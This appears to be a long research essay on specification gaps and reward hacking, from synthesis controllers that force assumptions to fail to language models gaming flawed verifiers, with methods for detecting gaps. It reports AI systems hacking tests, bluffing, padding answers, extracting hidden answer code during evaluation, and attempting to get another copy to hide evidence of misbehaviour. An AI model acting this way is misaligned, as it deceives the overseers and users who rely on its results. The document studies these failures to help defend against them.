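Reactive synthesis automatically builds a controller from a formula in temporal logic, a language for claims about what happens over time. The formula usually has the form "if the environment behaves in this way, the system meets these goals". A synthesis tool treats this as a game between the controller and the environment, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The resulting controller is correct by construction. But it also satisfies the formula when the environment breaks the assumption, even if the controller forced it to.

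Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare a controller that exploits the assumptions in its specification to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of his players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by training the team well, or by injuring a player himself in the last few minutes.

Their formal example is a controller that answers requests. Write r for a request and g for a grant. The specification is

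*(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g),*

where G means "always", F "eventually" and X "at the next step", and "¬r W g" means that no request comes until a grant does, if one ever does. The environment has to keep making requests forever but may not repeat a request before the controller has granted it. In return, the controller has to grant each request at the next step.

A controller that never grants anything satisfies this formula. The assumption requires the environment to keep making requests but to wait for a grant before making another. Since no grant ever arrives, the environment must either repeat its request too early or stop making requests. Either choice breaks the assumption, which makes the formula true.

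Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that a real tool behaves this way. They asked slugs, a widely available synthesis program, for a robot controller in a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | passage | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal and start | passage | robot's goal and start |

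Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so the only way between them is through the middle. The robot has to keep visiting both of its goals forever. The obstacle, which is another robot, might make this impossible by parking in the passage, so the specification assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting both of its own goals forever.

Under this assumption the robot can do its job by waiting for the obstacle to pass and then going through. The strategy from slugs instead has the robot stop doing its own task and block the obstacle. Once the obstacle reaches the upper row, the robot moves into the obstacle's lower goal and stays there. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so the assumption fails and the robot wins. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the passage instead.

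This is a true loophole solution, and slugs found it even though it only had to win, with no score to maximize. The earlier argument that an optimizer does much less damage if it only has to pass therefore needs a qualification, because it relied on the optimizer starting from an acceptable design or seldom finding a loophole. When the search normally finds a loophole first, a pass/fail specification is enough to cause trouble.

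### How to stop it

Bloem and colleagues trace the problem to how the formula ranks outcomes. The table shows the usual ranking and two alternatives they discuss. The numbers only show which outcomes are better within a column.

| Outcome | Usual formula | Goals matter even if the assumption fails | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, goals met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption broken, goals met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
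| Assumption holds, goals missed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption broken, goals missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the usual formula, breaking the assumption and missing the goals ranks equal to complete success. Under the second ranking, the controller still scores better by meeting its goals when something else breaks an assumption. For example, a flight control system may assume that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. Under the usual formula, it could stop serving all planes as soon as 100 arrive. The third ranking makes the robot's blockade the worst outcome.

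Bloem and colleagues say that a good controller should be correct, do its best when assumptions fail, keep trying when success isn't guaranteed, and help the environment fulfill the assumptions. They reviewed eleven approaches, and none met all four aims. Some are also easy to get around. One forbids the controller from violating certain requirements before the environment has violated its own. This rules out a controller that never grants a request, because it misses a deadline at the next step. But if the specification requires only that a grant come eventually, the controller doesn't fail at any particular step, so refusing every request works again.

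Another approach is to restrict the assumptions. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues argue in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) that an assumption makes sense only if the environment can fulfill it whatever the agent does. This rule would prevent a controller from forcing its environment to violate an assumption. It would also reject the maze example, because the robot can block the obstacle, and many useful assumptions about people or other machines that an agent could similarly prevent from holding.

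Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller instead. They require that the environment can still fulfill its assumption from every point the game can reach. The robot may not park on the obstacle's goal, because the environment could then no longer fulfill its assumption. No single run of the system can show whether this condition holds, because it concerns what remains possible. The specification's author therefore can't add it as another clause of the same logic, so the researchers had to change the algorithm.

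The researchers compared the old and new algorithms on mazes of five sizes. The old one always returned a strategy that blocked the obstacle. In a maze 3 cells wide with 20 rows, that strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the new algorithm's cooperative strategy had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. When the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the old algorithm's strategy needed 3,926 states, so most of the difference in size came from doing the task instead of blocking the obstacle. Although the new algorithm took longer, the researchers prove that its running time grows no faster than the old one's by the standard measure for algorithms of this kind.

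Majumdar and colleagues point out that the remedy relies on an assumption of its own. It requires only that the environment have some way to fulfill its assumption in the model, and a real environment may be unable to use that way. Suppose the obstacle has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery before it can reach the upper right, but the model doesn't include the battery. When the robot waits in the passage, the model still treats the obstacle as free to go to the upper right. In reality, the obstacle can't get back to recharge, so the robot and the obstacle may both wait forever.

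### Plans that depend on a model's errors

Any guarantee that rests on a model of the world, as in guaranteed safe AI, can fail even when the model is accurate nearly everywhere. The optimizer may choose a plan that looks best because the model is wrong about it.

In an invented example, a planner looks for the fastest route for a delivery van, and a verifier accepts any route that is safe according to a model learned from summer driving. The model is right about 999 of 1,000 routes, the fastest of which takes 30 minutes. The remaining route crosses a frozen lake. The model does not account for thin ice, so it treats the lake as open ground and wrongly predicts a safe trip of 12 minutes. A driver who picked routes at random would cross the lake about once in 1,000 trips, but the planner picks that route every time because it has the shortest predicted time of any route the verifier accepts.

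A low error rate measured on ordinary trips therefore can't support the earlier estimate of 99 percent safety, because the planner's route leads straight to the place where the model is wrong.

A common countermeasure is to penalize plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Developers can train several models on different samples of the data and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For example, five models might predict 12, 12, 14, 50 and 52 minutes for the lake, because only the last two were trained on samples that included a few slow trips on ice. The average is 28 minutes, so a planner that uses only the average still chooses the lake over the 30-minute road. If the planner adds the standard deviation of the predictions, about 19 minutes, the lake's score rises to 47, and the planner chooses the road as long as the models agree about it.

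But if none of the five models was trained on a trip across ice, they may all predict 12 minutes. The penalty is then zero, and the planner chooses the lake again. The penalty is a proxy for how wrong the model is, so a planner that minimizes predicted time plus penalty will tend to favor plans where all the models make the same error. Training more models on the same data does little to reduce these shared errors.

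Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking the plan in every world the developers consider possible. This would rule out the route across the lake, however fast it looked, but only if the developers had considered that the ice might be thin.

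## Whether a stronger optimizer makes a specification gap more dangerous

The planner sent a van across thin ice because it compared all 1,000 routes. If it had compared only ten, picked at random, the route across the lake would have been among them 1 time in 100. A weaker optimizer would have been safer, which suggests that specification gaps will become more dangerous as AI systems improve. But better systems can also do more tasks as intended, which makes loopholes less necessary.

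A stronger optimizer may search more (by trying more candidates or reasoning for longer), be better at the intended task, or be better at finding loopholes. A new AI model usually improves in all three ways at once, but they affect the danger of a specification gap differently.

### Loopholes as a share of accepted outputs

Suppose each attempt at a task yields an intended solution with probability h and a loophole solution with probability l, and the search returns the first output that the verifier accepts. The probability that this output is a loophole solution is

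*l / (l + h).*

The table keeps l the same and changes only how hard the intended task is.

| Task | h | l | Loophole share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99% |

A stronger optimizer raises the share of passing solutions that exploit a specification gap only if its rate of finding loopholes grows by a larger factor than its rate of solving the intended task. If both rates double, the share stays the same.

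As in the earlier sorting example, more search on any one task makes an accepted output more likely but doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are loophole solutions. On the hard task, 100 attempts produce an accepted output only about 10 percent of the time. 10,000 attempts almost always produce one, and 99 percent of accepted outputs are still loophole solutions.

More search can therefore raise the share of loophole solutions among accepted outputs across a set of tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. With one attempt per task, nearly all accepted outputs come from easy tasks, and only 0.4 percent are loophole solutions. With 10,000 attempts per task, the search passes nearly all of the tasks, and about half of its accepted outputs are loophole solutions. The share rises because the extra attempts let the optimizer pass hard tasks, which it can rarely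 pass without a loophole, even though each attempt at a given task is no more likely to use one than before.

### When the cheapest output wins

Now suppose the optimizer collects N accepted outputs and returns the cheapest. If loophole solutions are always cheaper, like a "sorting" routine that only fills a list with zeros, a single one among the N is enough. On the moderate task, the probability of returning a loophole solution is

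*1 − (10/11)ᴺ,*

which is 9 percent for one accepted output, 61 percent for 10 and 99 percent for 50. Collecting 50 accepted outputs takes about 4,500 attempts on average, far fewer than the 25,600 that Goedel-Prover made on its hardest problems.

Skill at the intended task gives much less protection here. On the easy task, only 1 in 501 accepted outputs is a loophole solution, but an optimizer that collects 1,000 accepted outputs and keeps the one with the lowest objective value still returns a loophole solution 86 percent of the time.

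More search helps if the further score ranks intended solutions higher instead. The optimizer then returns a loophole solution only if all N accepted outputs are loophole solutions. On the moderate task, that chance is already below 1 percent when N is 2. So whether more search makes a gap more dangerous depends a lot on which outputs the further score ranks higher.

### What training does to the share

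Training changes h and l themselves. In the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning, each possible output i has an adjustable number θᵢ, and the model produces that output with probability πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). This is called a softmax. Let P be the total probability of passing. If training follows the exact gradient of P on a single task, then θᵢ rises at a rate of πᵢ(1 − P) for an output that passes and falls at a rate of πᵢP for one that fails. For two passing outputs a and b, it follows that

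*d/dt ln(πₐ/π_b) = (1 − P)(πₐ − π_b).*

Both outputs earn the same reward, but the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other, because the model produces it more often and so gets more reinforcement for it. The effect fades as the pass rate approaches 100 percent.

Suppose a task has three possible outputs: one intended solution, one loophole solution and one failure. With the moderate task's starting probabilities, training with a verifier until the model passes 99 percent of the time reduces the loophole's share of accepted outputs from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. With the hard task's starting probabilities, the same training reduces the intended solution's share from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 30,000. Training with a verifier can therefore reduce the use of loopholes or entrench it, depending on whether the model initially finds the intended solution or the loophole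 more often.

However, the formula compares single outputs, and a task may have many correct programs but only one obvious loophole. If 100 correct programs have a probability of 0.01 percent each, they add up to 1 percent, as on the moderate task. But a loophole program with a probability of 0.1 percent is ten times as likely as any one of them, so training increases its share. This may matter in practice because loophole programs are often very short, which leaves little room for variation. Real models are more complicated, since reinforcing one correct program usually makes similar ones more likely too.

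### Sudden drops in early experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward not used in training. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also varied the training time, how precisely the agent could act or how well it could observe its surroundings.

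Larger networks ended up with less true reward under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were on the highway and could move faster, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

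Larger networks did no such harm with the other four proxies. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Another Riverraid proxy penalized jerky movement too little. Larger networks did no harm with that proxy, but longer training did, after a period in which both rewards rose. One of the five declines is also debatable. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. The larger network lowered the risk but used more insulin, which many patients would not call a failure.

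Most of the proxies still correlated positively with the true reward, even among the actions of trained agents, so a good correlation does not rule out a sudden drop in true reward. But these were small networks trained on graded rewards. The results are relevant when a specification is combined with a score such as speed, and much less relevant when the optimizer only has to pass the specification.

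### Two checkers for every answer

A more recent experiment measured the gap between proxy and goal on every answer a model gave during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain the decisions of access rules, which determine, for example, when an AI agent may use a tool. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any past violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and compute exactly which minimal sets of features settle a given decision. An ideal explanation cites the features in one such set and no irrelevant ones.

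The researchers degraded this exact checker in seven ways and used the degraded versions as rewards. The exact checker scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect training. The degraded version most similar to a specification gap measures only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision. It measures that correctly but does not penalize irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites all ten features gets full marks.

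Before this training, the main model (4 billion parameters) scored 0.731 on the exact measure. After 150 steps with the exact checker as the reward, it scored 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. After 150 steps with the sufficiency checker as the reward, it scored 0.667 and 0.639 on the exact measure, although the sufficiency checker gave the first of these runs 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In one late answer, it cited eight features when three settled the decision.

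Some flaws did little or no damage. Training with an outdated copy of the access rules, or with a language model as the judge, produced final scores close to those from the exact checker. Both checkers still ranked most good explanations above most bad ones. A checker that tested only whether the model named the right decision gave almost every answer full marks from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps because the rewards did not differ.

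In the original runs, training with the sufficiency checker lowered the score by 0.218 points compared with the exact checker. In ten further runs with different software and two models, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and in three of these runs it was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested several explanations for why the size of the drop varied, but none of them worked.

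With Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency checker did almost no damage (0.017) when the model started with an exact score of 0.672. When more preliminary training raised the starting score to 0.764, the damage rose to 0.087. A model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit a flaw in the check. But this is only one comparison, and the researchers trained nothing larger than 4 billion parameters. Their checkers also score explanations rather than check proofs.

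### Larger models and longer reasoning

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, compared models of different sizes on programming problems. The reward came from automatic tests with three deliberate flaws. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that reports being equal to anything. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones. After the same amount of training, the hack rate was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent for one with 7 billion and 65 percent for one with 14 billion. (They also trained a model with 32 billion parameters but left it out of this comparison.)

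The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49 percent around step 100, then fell to 12 percent as its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 percent. It also got better at recognizing the flaws. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14 percent as correct, and in 74 percent of cases it acknowledged that the output was wrong.

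This skill at finding loopholes apparently lasted even after training on better tests had stopped the model from using them. When the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hack rate dropped from 40 to 3 percent. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and its hack rate rose to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

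Longer reasoning can also increase the use of loopholes. In the puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains, Helff and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort and counted the answers that passed the check without giving a real rule. There were none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models they tested, the ten easier levels of the puzzle produced 40 such answers and the ten harder levels 458. The simple model predicts this pattern when h falls faster than l as tasks get harder. But these are counts rather than shares of accepted answers, so they don't show whether loopholes grew faster than honest solutions.

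The type of training may matter more than model size. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained with reinforcement learning from a verifier, never used the loophole in the train puzzles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a comparison within one model family. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the studies define hacking differently and give models different opportunities for it.

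A model may also be able to find loopholes and not use them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measures ability by asking three leading models to cheat on 1,860 benchmark tasks without showing them the checkers' code. They found ways to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of AI agents, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. These figures are closer to an upper limit on how often the same models would cheat unasked than to an estimate of it.

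### From 11 hours to more than 270

Cheating can make it hard to tell how strong a model is. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (more than 100, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

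| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. This again fits the idea that where honest success is rare, most successes come from exploiting loopholes.

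The result is weaker evidence that stronger models cheat more. Transformer notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating but not the longest horizon under METR's usual rule. But that rule lowers the score of any model that cheats, even on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can influence how much a model cheats.

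### Better models with smaller gaps

Stronger models do better in other comparisons. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command in a database language. Hidden tests combined those features without adding new requirements. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

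Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. Even the strongest had a gap. In terms of the simple model, h was higher for the stronger models. However, the size of the gap doesn't distinguish gaming from honest failure. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that the most common problem was a program whose features worked separately but not together. A weak model may write such a program because it can't write a better one.

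More search didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and in several settings the worst ones grew. In one task, an agent had to write a C compiler. During the search it produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected for the visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler. The table would not have satisfied a formal specification of a C compiler.

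*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also finds that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. It tests models on 21 text games with planted flaws and measures how often they exploit a flaw and how often they win without exploiting one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few exploits with many honest wins. But a model's behavior with one kind of flaw did not predict its behavior with another, so a good record on these games is limited evidence of how a model would handle a different kind of gap.

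A capable model could also warn people about a faulty specification. It needs the same skill to notice that a specification accepts an empty list whether it then reports the problem or returns the empty list. Beigi and colleagues similarly call a model's understanding of its evaluator "dual-use". Claude recognized the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture as a cheat, which suggests that current models can sometimes give such warnings. But if the reward depends only on passing, training gives a model no reason to report the loophole instead of using it.

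### Strength under proof checking

All the comparisons of weaker and stronger optimizers so far involve tests, graded rewards or answer checkers. The evidence about proofs is much thinner. Tan showed that a model with 7 billion parameters was enough to find trivial loopholes in weak specifications, while GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, has produced valid proofs of carefully written conjectures that have no known loophole. These two cases differ in both model strength and specification quality, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

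The Dafny experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which the models wrote their own specifications, is more useful here because it compared five sizes of one model trained in the same way. After imitation training, at every model size, between 52 and 55 percent of the verified specifications were at least as strong as the reference. Training on the verifier alone reduced this figure to 22 percent for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, but only to 40 percent for the largest, with 14 billion. The larger model could prove a larger number of substantive specifications, so it relied less on weak ones. Beigi and colleagues found the opposite with flawed tests, where larger models hacked much more.

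The two results may both follow from l/(l + h). Even the smallest model can write a trivially true specification, so extra capability mainly improves the honest work. Tricking a test harness takes some knowledge of how the harness works, and the smallest model in that experiment mostly failed to learn the trick. If this explanation is right, a stronger optimizer makes obvious gaps less dangerous and subtle ones more dangerous, so a developer who has already removed the obvious gaps from a specification would face more risk as the optimizer gets stronger.

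In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how skill at the intended task can decide the outcome of training. They gave 3-billion-parameter models logic problems in which a goal either does or doesn't follow from some facts and rules. A model can prove that the goal follows, or it can list everything that follows, to show that the goal isn't included. An exact checker can confirm both. But the researchers deliberately gave a smaller reward b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. When the goal doesn't follow, that claim is a bluff that always earns b, whereas an honest answer earns r if the list is right, which happens with probability p.

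An honest answer earns more on average than a bluff when pr is greater than b. With r = 1 and p = 0.66, for example, bluffing earns more if b is above 0.66. In the experiments, the model never ended up bluffing nearly all the time in runs where pr was greater than b at the start. When the researchers first trained a model to give more valid answers, which raised p, it stayed honest in all three runs at a payoff where the original model had stayed honest in none.

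Models' skill can also improve fast enough during training to change the result. In four runs with pr at 95 percent of b, the models at first bluffed more, then bluffed less as their honest answers became more accurate. By the end, they gave the honest verdict on 68 to 85 percent of the problems where bluffing was possible. In a control experiment, honest verdicts received a random reward with the same starting average whether or not the list was right, so getting better at the lists did not increase the reward. All of those runs ended in bluffing.

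The formula resembles the one for two passing outputs with unequal rewards, but it also has a term for the problems on which the goal does follow. Training on those problems reinforces the same verdict the model gives when it bluffs, so a model can drift toward bluffing for a while even when honesty is rewarded slightly more. Rewarding honesty much more isn't a complete solution either. In a similar experiment on finding bugs in programs, when pr was three times b, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

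The flaw in this experiment was in the reward assigned to the checker's verdicts; the checker and the logical statements were sound. The experiment therefore shows how a model's competence affects whether it takes an easy reward, but it doesn't test whether stronger models find more gaps in specifications. To test that, researchers could give provers of several strengths the same specifications, containing some known gaps, and count each prover's loophole solutions.

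### How often and how bad

Even if stronger optimizers use loopholes less often, each use may do more harm. The expected damage depends on how many outputs people accept, what share of them are loophole solutions, how often people miss these, and how much harm each missed one does. In an invented example, 9 percent of a weak model's accepted outputs are loophole solutions and reviewers catch 95 percent of those, so 0.45 percent of accepted outputs are undetected loophole solutions. If a stronger model uses loopholes in only 2 percent of its accepted outputs but reviewers catch just half of them, the undetected share is 1 percent, more than twice the weak model's.

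Some evidence suggests that loophole solutions can become harder to notice. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 mini openly listed the eastbound trains, whereas GPT-5 sometimes wrote an expression that looked like a general rule but named particular cars. Arunkumar and colleagues found that good average scores can also hide the damage. When they tested their trained models on access rules from real software, the model that had learned to pad its explanations was tied for the least precise but got the highest overall score, because it cited nearly everything and so rarely missed a relevant feature.

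The harm from each loophole also depends on what people use the model for. A program that returns 0 for every cowbell problem harms almost nobody, and its first user will probably notice. People tend to give stronger models larger tasks, where more can go wrong and people are less likely to read all of the code. In *SpecBench*, the worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large tasks went well.

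A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehavior, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

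## Whether specifications can be repaired faster than they are exploited

If loophole solutions become harder to notice as models improve, people can't count on spotting a bad output and then fixing the specification. Even when they do notice, bad outputs accumulate in the meantime. If an AI system submits 1,000 programs a day that use the same loophole, and its users take ten days to notice, they will have accepted 10,000 bad programs. After a late repair, a trained model can also keep the skill it learned from exploiting the specification, as in Beigi's experiment. So the number of gaps people can find before optimization starts matters a lot.

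### Replacing part of a requirement with "false"

In model checking, software examines every state a design can reach to see whether a stated property holds. For example, chip designers may want every request for a shared connection to be granted eventually. If a mistake in the model prevents requests from arriving, the property holds vacuously and the designers see a pass.

Vacuity detection catches this by changing the property and checking again. The tool replaces "a grant eventually follows" with "false", which makes the property impossible to satisfy after any request. If the property still passes, no request ever arrived, and the part about grants made no difference. In general, a property passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with any other formula without changing the verdict. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the method as a search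 for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened.

In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. However, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that some studies report vacuous passes that the engineers did not consider a problem, and that some versions of the vacuity check are slow enough that users may wait a long time for results they don't care about.

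Replacing part of a specification with "false" also exposes several of the loopholes described earlier. A program whose preconditions contradict each other still verifies with "false" as its postcondition. The check also catches the robot that wins by blocking the obstacle, provided it does so in every run, because the robot satisfies "if the obstacle keeps visiting its goals, then false". If a sorting specification says only that no element is larger than a later one, a routine that returns the empty list still passes when "no larger than" becomes "false", since an empty list has no pairs to compare.

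Vacuity detection can show that part of a specification has no effect on whether a program passes, but not that a part is missing. It therefore doesn't catch a routine that returns all zeros. The routine's output contains pairs, so the altered specification fails and the original looks meaningful. Tan's cowbell program also goes undetected, because 0 satisfies "the result is at least 0" but not "false".

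### Answers that a specification should reject

Testers can find missing parts of a specification by supplying wrong outputs and checking whether the specification rejects them, as the *SpecRL* reward did during training. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) recommends two measurements that don't need a finished program, only a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The first is whether the specification accepts every correct output, and the second is the fraction of outputs it rejects after they have been altered.

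Dafny tests can check a specification. When a test calls a method and asserts something about the result, Dafny tries to prove the assertion using only the method's preconditions and postconditions, not its body. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that looks for a value in an array and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. One generated specification required that a result of −1 mean the value is absent, and that a result of 0 or more be a correct position. It didn't mention results below −1, so a method that always returned −7 would satisfy it. Dafny verified the program against this specification, but the tests failed because Dafny couldn't rule out results below −1.

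A specification can also be too strict, for instance by requiring the method to return the value's first position when any position would do. Faria and colleagues catch this with assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. For a search for 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3], Dafny should not be able to prove from the specification that the answer is 0.

Testing a specification with wrong answers reveals only the gaps that those answers probe. Lahiri wants the answers to resemble natural mistakes, the kind that people and AI systems actually make. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but an optimizer may produce something no programmer would write by accident, so testers who expect an optimizer should also include unnatural answers.

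### Breaking the program on purpose

Testers can also damage a correct program and run the verifier again. They might change < to ≤ or delete a line. If the damaged program, called a mutant, still verifies, the specification doesn't depend on whatever they changed.

Mutation testing can expose a requirement that nobody thought to write down. For example, the function described earlier erases a secret key from memory before it returns. If a tester deletes the line that erases the key, the function still meets a specification of its return value, and the tester may well ask why the line was there. But this works only if the program already has the missing property. If the programmer never thought of erasing the key, there is no line to delete. Somebody also has to examine each surviving mutant, because some changes are harmless. Swapping < for ≤ in a sort of whole numbers, for instance, may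 change only how it handles equal values.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used mutants to generate ten wrong answers for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. A language model then tried to prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that a candidate specification accepted a wrong answer. In every group evaluated, the specifications that had accepted all the correct answers also passed this step. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications of simple programs tend to be precise once they pass enough positive tests. But the step may have been too lenient, because the researchers didn't ask for a proof when the model judged that a specification rejected a wrong answer. Mutants are also a mild test, because a mutated sorting routine is usually only slightly wrong, unlike a routine that just returns zeros.

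### Attacking the checker before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to checkers that assign rewards. The researcher generates many kinds of wrong answers, runs each through both the checker and a stricter reference version, and lists those that only the checker accepts. Each one suggests a repair, after which the process starts again with new wrong answers.

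The experiments used small tasks and checkers with deliberate bugs. One checker judged tool calls, the structured requests an AI system sends to other software. At first it looked only for the required fields, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, checking the values of the arguments to 187, rejecting extra fields to 124, rejecting duplicates to 62, and requiring an exact format to 0. Without such repairs, simple search found an exploit within four queries in all 100 trials, both on tool calls and on arithmetic problems.

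None of these was a proof checker, but fuzzing could well have found the bug that let DeepSeek's smaller prover pass incomplete proofs, since that was also an error in the software around the kernel. Fuzzing is much less useful against a specification gap. It lists only disagreements between the checker and the reference, so it misses every solution that exploits a requirement the author left out of both.

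### What human reviewers miss

People can read the specification, as Amrollahi and colleagues propose for benchmarks and as Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős. Reading needs no test data and can catch almost any kind of gap, but readers overlook things.

Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a method that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but an automated check found that the empty list always satisfies it, because nothing requires the common elements to appear in the result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" repaired it. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labelers had missed.

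Another of Lahiri's examples has a specification that is too weak. A user wants to remove from a list every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri's specification requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs once in the original be in the result. The output [1, 3, 3, 4] meets both requirements, so a program can satisfy the specification while adding a duplicate.

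People may do better judging examples than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri worked on, generates several candidate programs from a user's request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one such input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. If someone asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that returns repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. This fits Krentsel's argument that people can judge a behavior more easily than they can state the rule behind it. But if every candidate program misreads the request in the same way, their outputs won't differ on that point, and TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

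### How good machine-written specifications are

Writing and checking specifications takes so much expert time that most plans for repairing them quickly rely on AI for at least part of the work. Recent studies report very different results, mainly because they test AI on different tasks.

Faria and colleagues had the most favorable results. They removed all the formal annotations from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote new annotations, with up to nine rounds of repair based on Dafny's error messages. Dafny verified 98.2 percent of the programs, and the preconditions and postconditions of 106 of the 110 (96.4 percent) were logically equivalent to expert versions. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strict, and three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description ruled out. Tests that Dafny should fail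 to prove exposed all four errors, and Claude then corrected them.

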